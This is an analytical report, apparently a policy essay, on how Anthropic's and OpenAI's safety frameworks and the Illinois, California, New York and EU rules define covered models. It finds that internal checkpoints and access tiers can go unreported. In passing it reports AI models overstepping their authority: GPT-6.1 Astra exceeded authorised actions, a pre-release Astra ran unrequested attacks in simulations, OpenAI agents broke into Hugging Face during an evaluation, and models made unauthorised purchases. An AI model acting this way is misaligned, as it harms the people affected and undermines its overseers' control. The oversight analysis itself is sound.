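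Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must produce a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also produce one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated R&D than any it has analysed. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination.

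### Product names and code names

Anthropic published its latest *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August 2026 with a coverage date of 15 July, so it used the full 30 days allowed. The report's section headings include a product name, "Mythos 5", and a label for an unreleased model, "Model 2". Another heading covers "Models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2". According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company had developed two successors to Mythos 5, called Model 1 and Model 2, and its staff used Model 2 heavily to write software and automate engineering work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release Model 2.

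These names are enough to follow an argument about risk, but they do not identify a particular set of weights. In an appendix to the February report, Anthropic listed all Claude models by release date. Early checkpoints, fine-tuned variants and copies that staff run without safeguards have no release date, so they have no natural place in such a list. The policy does not require version identifiers, hashes or a list of variants.

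Code names can also make models hard to track. METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and published its findings in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists the unreleased models in that study: Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October, and an older one called "Unreleased 2022". METR's researchers wrote that Anthropic had given them these code names and that they understood its internal names to be different. The newspaper's list has no Model 1, and readers can't tell from it whether Anthropic released, renamed or dropped that model.

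Anthropic could settle such questions by giving METR a hash of each model's weights, which would not expose the weights themselves.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one model with two levels of safeguards, and Fable 5 has the stricter level. It describes their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same way. Each pair of names therefore refers to two access tiers that share one set of weights. Some of what Anthropic reports about a pair applies to both tiers, and some applies to only one.

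According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. The earlier Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, so a higher number in a product name does not guarantee a higher score on every test. Because abilities learned in training belong to the weights, Fable 5 has the same underlying ability as Mythos 5, although its safeguards might block some of the work.

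Protection against theft also belongs to the weights, since a thief who copied the files would get neither tier's classifiers.

Defences against distillation, by contrast, apply to one tier. Distillation means training another model on a model's outputs to copy its abilities. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a defence in which a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, paraphrases the visible, reasoning-like text a model produces between its uses of tools. It shortens passages of 50 to 500 tokens, which leaves a copier with less to learn from. To test its defences, Anthropic trained base models on transcripts from its service. The defences clearly reduced the copies' gains on coding and cybersecurity tests, but the results in biology were mixed.

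As of the coverage date, this rewriting applied only to Fable 5, so treating the result as a fact about "the model" would wrongly include Mythos 5. For a few days after launch, the result did not cover all of Fable 5 either, because a bug weakened the defence on one of the surfaces customers use to reach it.

Anthropic's policy allows exemptions from classifiers for "trusted users". In 2024, the company described how it planned to choose them, in a description it called non-binding. General users would get the standard safeguards. Anthropic would vet any partner who needed different ones, considering the partner's overall trustworthiness and how beneficial the proposed use was.

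### Three test cases for the scope rule

If Anthropic had released a model on 16 July 2026, the day after the coverage date, the August report would not have had to cover it. The next report is due by mid-February 2027, about seven months after that release. Anthropic would have to produce an earlier analysis only if it judged the model significantly more capable than those it had already analysed.

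*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, points out that the August report's coverage date fell before the release of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic released the model before the report came out. The report would have covered Opus 5 under version 3.0 of the policy, but did not have to under version 3.4.

Risk Reports also use a coverage date rather than an audit period, so if Anthropic released a model on 16 July and withdrew it before the next coverage date, no report would have to cover it. The audit rules for certificate authorities prevent a similar omission for revoked certificates.

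If Anthropic trains an internal model and judges it no riskier than the models it has already covered, the new model is out of scope unless Anthropic deploys it for large-scale autonomous research. This is reasonable because a developer produces many checkpoints, and a full analysis of each would make the important ones harder to find. But the policy does not require Anthropic to list the models it considered and left out, or to say why. An outsider therefore can't tell whether anyone assessed a model that was left out.

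The comparison can also let risk build up between reports. Suppose risk could be scored, the last Risk Report covered a model at 100, and a difference of 10 counted as significant. Anthropic then publishes a system card for a model at 108 and starts using an internal model at 115. The next Risk Report must cover the internal model, because it is 15 points above the model in the last one. But no analysis is due before then, because the internal model is only 7 points above the one in the system card. Real risk assessments have no such scale, so small increases are even harder to notice.

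Safeguards can also vary inside the company. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, that it was building controls to stop employees "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations". A list of internal models would not show which of them employees could run that way.

The last case is a vetted customer whose requests skip the classifiers. The report covers the model if it is publicly deployed. Anthropic must also describe the model's safeguards as of the coverage date, which under its policy include controlled exemptions for trusted users. The policy therefore allows the exemption, but it does not require Anthropic to say how many customers are exempt, from which classifiers, or on what grounds.

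For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic unintentionally left its bioweapons classifiers off on the platforms where contractors rated its models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The Russian technology site iXBT gives more detail in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). About 50,000 vetted contractors used the platforms. A setting meant only for Anthropic's staff had switched off both blocking and logging, so no system monitored the traffic.

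When Anthropic found the problem, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as suspicious, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Anthropic found no clearly malicious use, which is somewhat reassuring, but people read only 62 of the transcripts closely.

Anthropic published its February Risk Report while the classifiers were still off, and the report did not treat the contractor platforms as a source of risk. A list of access tiers and the classifiers that ran on each might have exposed the mistake, whereas a correct list of model names would not have.

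### External review

Section 3.6 of the policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers.

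The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. At least one of them must receive each section of the report, with only the redactions that Anthropic needs for legal reasons. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers address whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree, how Anthropic could reduce the risks, and whether the redactions are reasonable. They may publish criticism but not confidential details such as a model's architecture or size.

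These instructions do not tell reviewers to check that the list of models is complete. Reviewers could object that the report lacks information about a missing model, but only if they already knew about the model. Under the policy, Anthropic also promises a third-party review of its compliance with the main procedures about once a year. This is closer to what a certificate authority's auditor does, but Anthropic does not promise to publish the result.

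METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak survey of staff. METR noted that both the report and its own review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and therefore not Mythos Preview.

For the August report, METR reviewed two sections separately. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, which section 3.6 does not allow it to do with a full review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

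METR had much better access, including extensive non-public data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

One way to reach the threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold combined gain. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). AI must plausibly account for much of the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

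METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The estimate depends on which models it includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed.

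Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic said it had met the threshold in a 10 November filing for its stock market listing, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner observes that both statements can be true, since one concerns the company's progress and the other a single model.

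The difference matters for external review because the policy requires a review when a report covers a highly capable *model*. Anthropic could therefore declare the threshold met and still hold that none of its current models triggers the requirement. The wording allows this narrow reading, although Anthropic has been inviting reviews anyway.

### Flexibility and its critics

Anthropic's main argument for a flexible policy is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The company also says that it can't specify in advance which tests will matter, and that fixed lists of controls have proved too rigid.

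In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished a round of evaluations three days late and that the delay improved their quality. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed work. It defends the coverage date on similar grounds, saying that staff can write a more thorough report if they don't have to add last-minute changes.

Mowshowitz objects to the month's delay, which he writes would have seemed fine a year ago, but "now it seems like quite a while". The delay itself seems defensible, since certificate authorities may take about three times as long to publish an audit report. But the certificate authorities' public register provides information between reports. Anthropic's system cards serve a similar purpose for the models it releases, but nothing does so for its internal models.

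His broader criticism, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so readers have to trust the company. He calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". This is slightly overstated, because outsiders can check whether a report came out on time and whether Anthropic disclosed its redactions. But he is right that the terms can change. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and revised its research threshold in two of the versions after 3.0. That threshold determines when external review is compulsory, so redefining it can change which reports need review. Anthropic records each change in a public log, so readers can work out which rules applied to which report.

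Anthropic has separate compliance documents for legal requirements that go beyond the policy. The sharpest complaint, from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's policy work, is that its "frontier compliance framework" has no binding provisions on internal deployments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's wider criticisms by listing costly steps the company had taken for safety. Mowshowitz's summary of the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes aggressive filtering of biological content, the delayed release of Mythos, and the company's extensive reports and system cards. These steps have real costs, but they do not let outsiders find out which models Anthropic is running internally.

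## OpenAI's two frameworks and the access levels of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI divides its safety commitments between two documents. The Preparedness Framework is voluntary and covers a model if OpenAI thinks it could plausibly pose a severe risk that existing safeguards do not address. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations and covers models that fit definitions in Californian and European Union law. Both cover GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Astra's safeguards depend on the user's access tier, but neither framework requires OpenAI to publish a list of the tiers.

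### Covered systems in the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets requirements for "covered systems" but never defines the term. Its scope rule instead covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks at that level. A Safeguards Report is an internal document that describes how a deployment could cause severe harm and how well OpenAI's protections work.

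OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it creates new ones. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The framework gives four examples of covered deployments:

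- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally;
- any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents that only OpenAI uses;
- a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights, if earlier reports no longer reasonably apply;
- an incremental update or distilled model with an unexpectedly significant increase in capability.

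Under the last example, the framework applies only after OpenAI notices the increase. A footnote adds that models OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from a model below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures, so OpenAI doesn't have to repeat its work for each one. The footnote doesn't cover copies of a model above the threshold, such as Astra, so it is unclear whether a quantized Astra would inherit the original's rating or need its own assessment.

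Some duties apply before a model is released, or even if it never is. A High model needs security controls during development, and one that is High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whatever OpenAI plans to do with it. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company will select "an appropriate checkpoint" for the framework to cover. Other checkpoints from the same training run could then go untested.

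The Safety Advisory Group, a committee that OpenAI's leadership appoints, decides doubtful cases. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions internally and lets employees request a summary of test results. OpenAI does not promise outsiders a list of the models the group considered and left out.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the blog AI Lab Watch, judged this version better than its predecessor, partly because it addresses misalignment during internal use. It objected that the sections on safeguards do not state how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The scope rule is similarly weak because it relies on words such as "plausible", "substantial" and "significant" without quantifying them.

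### Model reports under the Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its scope from California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act, whose definitions depend partly on the computing power used in training. It sets a lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework, including any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers risks that the Preparedness Framework does not track in the same way, including harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

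The framework's risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has released to outside users. They also cover internal models "in some cases", which the framework doesn't specify, but only for the risk that a model evades oversight. An internal model that was unusually good at designing weapons, but showed no sign of evading oversight, would therefore seem to be outside these assessments until OpenAI prepared to release it. The framework's security measures do cover unreleased weights, through encryption, access controls and monitoring.

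For each model in scope, OpenAI records the results of its assessment in a Safety and Security Model Report, known as a transparency report under California law. It also publishes details in a system card or similar document at launch. Each Model Report covers one model and needs updating as that model changes, whereas Anthropic's Risk Reports each cover many models as of a single coverage date.

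Where the EU AI Act applies, OpenAI promises to update a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. This could happen because further training changed the model's capabilities, OpenAI connected the model to more of its systems, or a serious incident occurred. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice, or OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month.

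The exception for planned releases could leave a gap. If OpenAI skips a report update because a better model is due in three weeks, then cancels that model, the old report stays as it was. The framework does not specify whether OpenAI must then make the skipped update.

### The promised rewrite

OpenAI had no Critical models when it wrote the current Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and it expected to update the document before it had one. It would halt further development of any model that reached that level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be.

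On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and stronger encryption of the weights. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework. The next day, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that another version was in preparation. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policy pages, found that OpenAI's safety page no longer featured the 2025 framework.

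Removing a link to a policy does not withdraw the policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which classed Astra as Critical on 1 September, did not mention a new version, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used the 2025 definition of Critical two days later. OpenAI therefore seems to have reached the Critical level before making the update it had expected to make first. Its August posts announced no change to the Frontier Governance Framework, which requires OpenAI to publish a changelog within 30 days of any material update.

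It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. It stopped some training and restarted a large run only on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements. It also judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. But the 2025 framework called for a Critical standard, and OpenAI did not present the controls listed in its August posts as that standard. Outsiders therefore have no fixed standard for judging which work on Astra should have stopped, or when it could resume.

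### Who gets which Astra

Astra has access tiers mainly because it is skilled at cyberattacks. OpenAI says it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By default, Astra refuses disallowed requests for help with cyberattacks. In a test using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), it refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers provide further protection.

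The table lists the main tiers. The last column lists details that *Path to Astra* omits, although OpenAI may have given some of them elsewhere.

| Tier | Users | Safeguards | Framework | Not stated in *Path to Astra* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Users of ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API | Refusals, cyber classifiers and a monitor for unauthorised actions | Both | Exactly which cyber requests Astra refuses |
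| Higher-risk accounts | Accounts that OpenAI considers more likely to misuse Astra | Broader refusals and monitoring with more context | Both | How OpenAI assesses an account |
| Alpha testers | A small group doing advanced cybersecurity work | Access to advanced cyber capabilities | Both, apparently | The number of testers, how OpenAI chose them, and which safeguards it relaxed |
| Daybreak Blue | Users doing defensive work, after the alpha testers | Access to advanced cyber capabilities | Both, apparently | The entry requirements, the start date, and which safeguards OpenAI relaxes |
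| Internal use | OpenAI's staff and its own training and evaluation runs | Encrypted checkpoints, monitoring of all tool use, and alignment tests before internal use | Preparedness Framework; the other "in some cases" | How many staff have access, and whether any can bypass the controls |

The framework column is partly inferred, because neither document mentions Astra or its tiers. The two tiers for selected outsiders are marked "apparently" because neither framework specifies whether giving a model to a handful of testers counts as external deployment.

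According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, which cites the security company NeuralTrust AI, the users of the wider Daybreak programme are vetted cyber defence organisations, infrastructure maintainers and security researchers. This secondhand description suggests who can apply but does not specify which classifiers OpenAI turns off for them.

Safeguards can also differ within a tier. If the monitor flags an action in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review it and continue, but in the API the task stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI applies stricter rules on subjects such as self-harm and sexual content to users it knows or predicts to be under 18. A complete list would therefore need to record the product and the type of account as well as the tier.

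The Preparedness Framework allows for such differences. OpenAI can argue that a deployment is safe because the model resists misuse, because monitors would catch misuse in time, or because the people with access can be trusted. The public tier relies mainly on the first two arguments, while the vetted tiers rely more on the third. Evidence that Astra resists jailbreaks would therefore do little to show that OpenAI had vetted its testers properly.

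Expanding a tier can also change the argument. If OpenAI admitted thousands of new organisations to Daybreak Blue, the risk of a stolen or misused account might grow even if the weights stayed the same. The framework would cover this expansion if the expansion made the existing Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applicable, and the Safety Advisory Group would decide doubtful cases.

### What the published tests measured

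A test result applies to the configuration tested. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI adds that the results reflect Daybreak Blue access, "not the default production configuration". If an ordinary customer asked for the same attacks, the model would probably refuse or a classifier would intervene.

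The Preparedness Framework calls for evaluations with a negligible rate of refusals, because an attacker might find a way around a model's refusals. If OpenAI tested only the public configuration, a dangerous model could look harmless until someone found a working jailbreak.

Astra's result on one biology test falls below or above the warning threshold depending on how refusals are counted. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions and a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, equivalent to 38 correct answers. When OpenAI counted refusals and partial answers made for safety reasons as successes, the score rose to 90%, equivalent to 54. The higher figure is an upper bound, since Astra might have got some of those questions wrong, but it is the safer one to use when judging what the weights could do without their training to refuse.

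Outside testers also used different versions of Astra. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received a pre-release checkpoint, a "helpful-only" checkpoint without the usual biological refusals, and two configurations with safeguards. It ran its capability tests with OpenAI's production classifiers off. The pre-release checkpoint scored 57.8% on a virology test, and the helpful-only checkpoint scored 83% on reproducing biological AI models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a version that the card calls "near-final" and "representative".

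Tests of behaviour need the same care as tests of ability. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of simulated runs with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. This result doesn't show how often Astra would do so in OpenAI's public service.

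Even a written instruction can change the result. In simulated office work, OpenAI tested its models with and without a policy telling them when to ask the user for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. For Astra, the figures were 3.4% and 3.0%. A report that gave only Sol's result with the policy would have shown less than half the rate measured without it.

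The system card has also changed since Astra's release. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores on 22 September after finding that it had misconfigured the tests. On the same day it added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later one on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. These additions are easy to follow in the card's change log, but a citation of "the Astra system card" now needs to include a date and the name of the model. OpenAI also warns in the card that the comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch.

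### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI reportedly still planned to use it as the base for further training, so its weights would remain in use even though customers could not get the model.

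The Preparedness Framework covered GPT-6.1 Astra as a frontier model intended for external deployment until OpenAI shelved the release. The framework would still cover the model as an internal agent if it substantially advanced the capability frontier, or as a checkpoint that OpenAI selected during development.

The rule for Critical models is a firmer basis. It applies to models that have reached the Critical level or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". OpenAI had already rated the original Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, so a forecast that its successor would not reach that level would be hard to justify. But the framework does not automatically give a successor the same rating, and OpenAI makes the forecast itself.

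The Frontier Governance Framework's security measures extend to unreleased models, so they probably protect GPT-6.1 Astra's weights from theft. The framework's risk assessments are less certain to apply. A model that exceeds its authority might also try to evade oversight, so GPT-6.1 Astra could be one of the internal cases they are meant to cover, but OpenAI has not published a test for deciding this.

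The monitoring rules OpenAI announced in August are clearer. They require monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. GPT-6.1 Astra would almost certainly be covered, whatever its name or release status. OpenAI introduced the rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and use of a model with tools. The new rules are currently in a company post, and OpenAI has not yet said how it will write them into the Preparedness Framework.

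None of these commitments clearly requires a public report on GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI promises to publish Preparedness results for "major deployments", but a shelved model is not deployed externally. OpenAI could therefore be committed to strict safeguards for the model without having to show outsiders that they were in place.

Further training would produce new checkpoints, and GPT-6.1 Astra's test results would not automatically apply to them. If OpenAI released one of them under a new name, it would have to assess that model and publish the results. But neither framework expressly requires OpenAI to name the checkpoint a released model was trained from. Customers might never learn that their model was trained from one the company had held back, unless OpenAI considered that history decisive in its decision to deploy.

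## The Illinois audit law and other legal definitions of a covered model

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), on 6 July 2026. California, New York and the European Union require developers to report on the safety of their most powerful models, but do not require a yearly compliance audit. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. But the law does not require auditors to list the models and versions they examined, or to test whether the developer's list is complete.

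### The compute threshold

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as SB 315 is formally called, applies to "frontier models". These are general-purpose models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, such as additions and multiplications. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If the original run used C_0 operations and later rounds used c_1 to c_n, the law covers the model when

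C_0 + c_1 + … + c_n > 10^26.

A developer therefore can't avoid the law by splitting training into stages. A model that used 0.95 × 10^26 operations in its first run and 0.1 × 10^26 in reinforcement learning has a total of 1.05 × 10^26, so it is a frontier model. But on a literal reading, the law does not cover the checkpoint saved after the first run, because its total is only 0.95 × 10^26, even though it holds most of what the finished model learned.

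Outsiders can rarely check the total. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per training token. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If the developer keeps either number secret, outsiders have to guess it. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses the same threshold, but it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year and to consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered.

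The threshold can also miss small but capable models. According to an article in the National Law Review, New York's original law covered companies with enough revenue that distilled smaller models from frontier models, even when their own training used much less computing power. New York's amended definition has no such clause, and neither do the laws in Illinois and California. A distilled model could therefore fall outside all three laws, no matter how much of the original model's ability it kept.

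Most of the duties in Illinois apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Companies that only host another developer's model are generally exempt. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) makes this point about New York, and Illinois likewise defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model. A pure hosting company that converted a frontier model to another number format, as hosts have done with Llama 4 Maverick, would probably not have to file a report. It is less clear whether a company that fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model would have to, because the training compute total includes the original run by another developer.

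### "Substantially modified" versions

A frontier developer in Illinois must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The Act does not define a substantial modification, but it requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they manage catastrophic risk and how they determine when a model has changed enough to need a report.

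A developer could base its rule on extra training compute, test scores or a committee's judgement, and the Act doesn't favour any of these. Because the Act also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, a precise rule carries some legal risk. A developer that promised a new report after any two-point rise on a biology test could face a penalty for failing to publish one, whereas a promise to report "meaningful" changes would be hard to break. The Act caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

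The report must give the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and any "generally applicable" restrictions on use, along with the developer's website and a way to contact it. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement. Neither list includes a version identifier or a hash. Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims", but a program can't match a summary to a version if the summary doesn't identify the version.

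The framework and audit requirements begin on 1 January 2028, but the clause on transparency reports has no start date, so it appears to take effect with the rest of the Act on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) gives 2028 for the reports, which does not fit the statute's wording. If the reports start in 2027, Illinois will require them for substantially modified versions a year before it requires large developers to explain what they mean by "substantially modified". The delay should matter little for developers that also operate in California, where SB 53 requires the same explanation.

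### Internal use and unreleased weights

The Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger a transparency report. Giving a model to outsiders mainly to research, develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment either. Giving a checkpoint to an outside laboratory to test for dangerous abilities would therefore not trigger a report, but giving it to a bank to find flaws in the bank's own software probably would.

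Other duties still apply to internal models. The framework must describe how the developer reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and how it manages the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large developer must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't obtain these summaries through freedom of information requests.

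Officials could learn from these summaries about models that outsiders have never heard of. But developers must only summarise any assessment. They don't have to list every internal model and show that someone assessed it, so a checkpoint that a developer overlooked would not appear in any summary.

The framework must also describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, including by its own staff. This requirement has the broadest scope in the Act, because it applies whether or not a model is new, substantially modified or in use. To meet it reliably, a developer would need to know where all its unreleased weights are, but the Act does not require a written inventory of them.

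From 2027, large developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement with the agency. The statement must identify the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts, but it does not have to name the company's models. It must also contain "all the information required by the Agency". It is unclear whether the agency could use this clause to ask for a list of models.

### What the auditor must report

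The yearly audit covers compliance with the whole section of the Act that contains the rules on the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents.

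The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, and any material deviations;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls;
- the personnel involved, and how the auditor managed conflicts of interest;
- the methodology and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

Unlike an audit report on a certificate authority, an audit report under the Illinois law does not have to name each item in scope, state the first and last day of the period it covers, or include fingerprints.

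Suppose a developer deployed nine versions of a model during the year, judged four of them substantially modified, and published four reports. An auditor who read only those reports could find nothing wrong with them. The auditor would have to examine the other five versions to test the developer's judgement, and would have to check deployment records instead of relying on a list from management to discover that there were nine.

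A good auditor might do this anyway. The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and financial auditors routinely test whether accounts leave anything out. The auditor could also explain how it found the versions in the description of methodology. But an auditor could read the Act more narrowly and still produce every item it requires. Developers may also restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials, which could make it harder to compare a long list of checkpoints with storage records.

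The public will receive a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of the developer receiving it. The emergency management agency and the attorney general will also receive the redacted copy and can request access to the report, but the Act allows redactions there too. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) describes the arrangement this way, whereas the National Law Review's alert says that the full reports go to the state. The Act is not entirely consistent, since it exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public disclosure but gives officials no clear right to obtain one. A developer could redact version names or training details as trade secrets if it described and justified the redaction as far as secrecy allowed.

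A ban on false statements takes effect in 2027 and offers some protection before the audits start. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a large one may not mislead people about its compliance with its framework. A company that announced it had tested every deployed version, knowing it had skipped one, would probably break the law. The ban does not cover statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a company that missed a version despite careful records would have a defence. A company that published no list would have made no claim of completeness to challenge.

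### California, New York and the EU Code of Practice

Much of the wording in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act is identical to that of the Illinois law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their frameworks, including substantial modification. California and Illinois require only a description of the developer's approach. SB 53 does not set particular standards for these disclosures, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Pozza, Scott and White report that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the RAISE Act, and those rules might eventually define "substantially modified."

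Neither state requires a compliance audit. NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that New York's version required one audit when a developer became large enough to qualify, but the amended Act's sections on transparency and reporting do not require any.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can show that they meet their duties for such models by following the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A developer that signs the Code sends a Model Report to the AI Office before placing the model on the market. The report must describe the versions on the market or in use, including differences in their risks and safeguards. This requirement comes closer to a scope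 list than anything in the three state laws, although the Code does not require hashes and the full report is not public.

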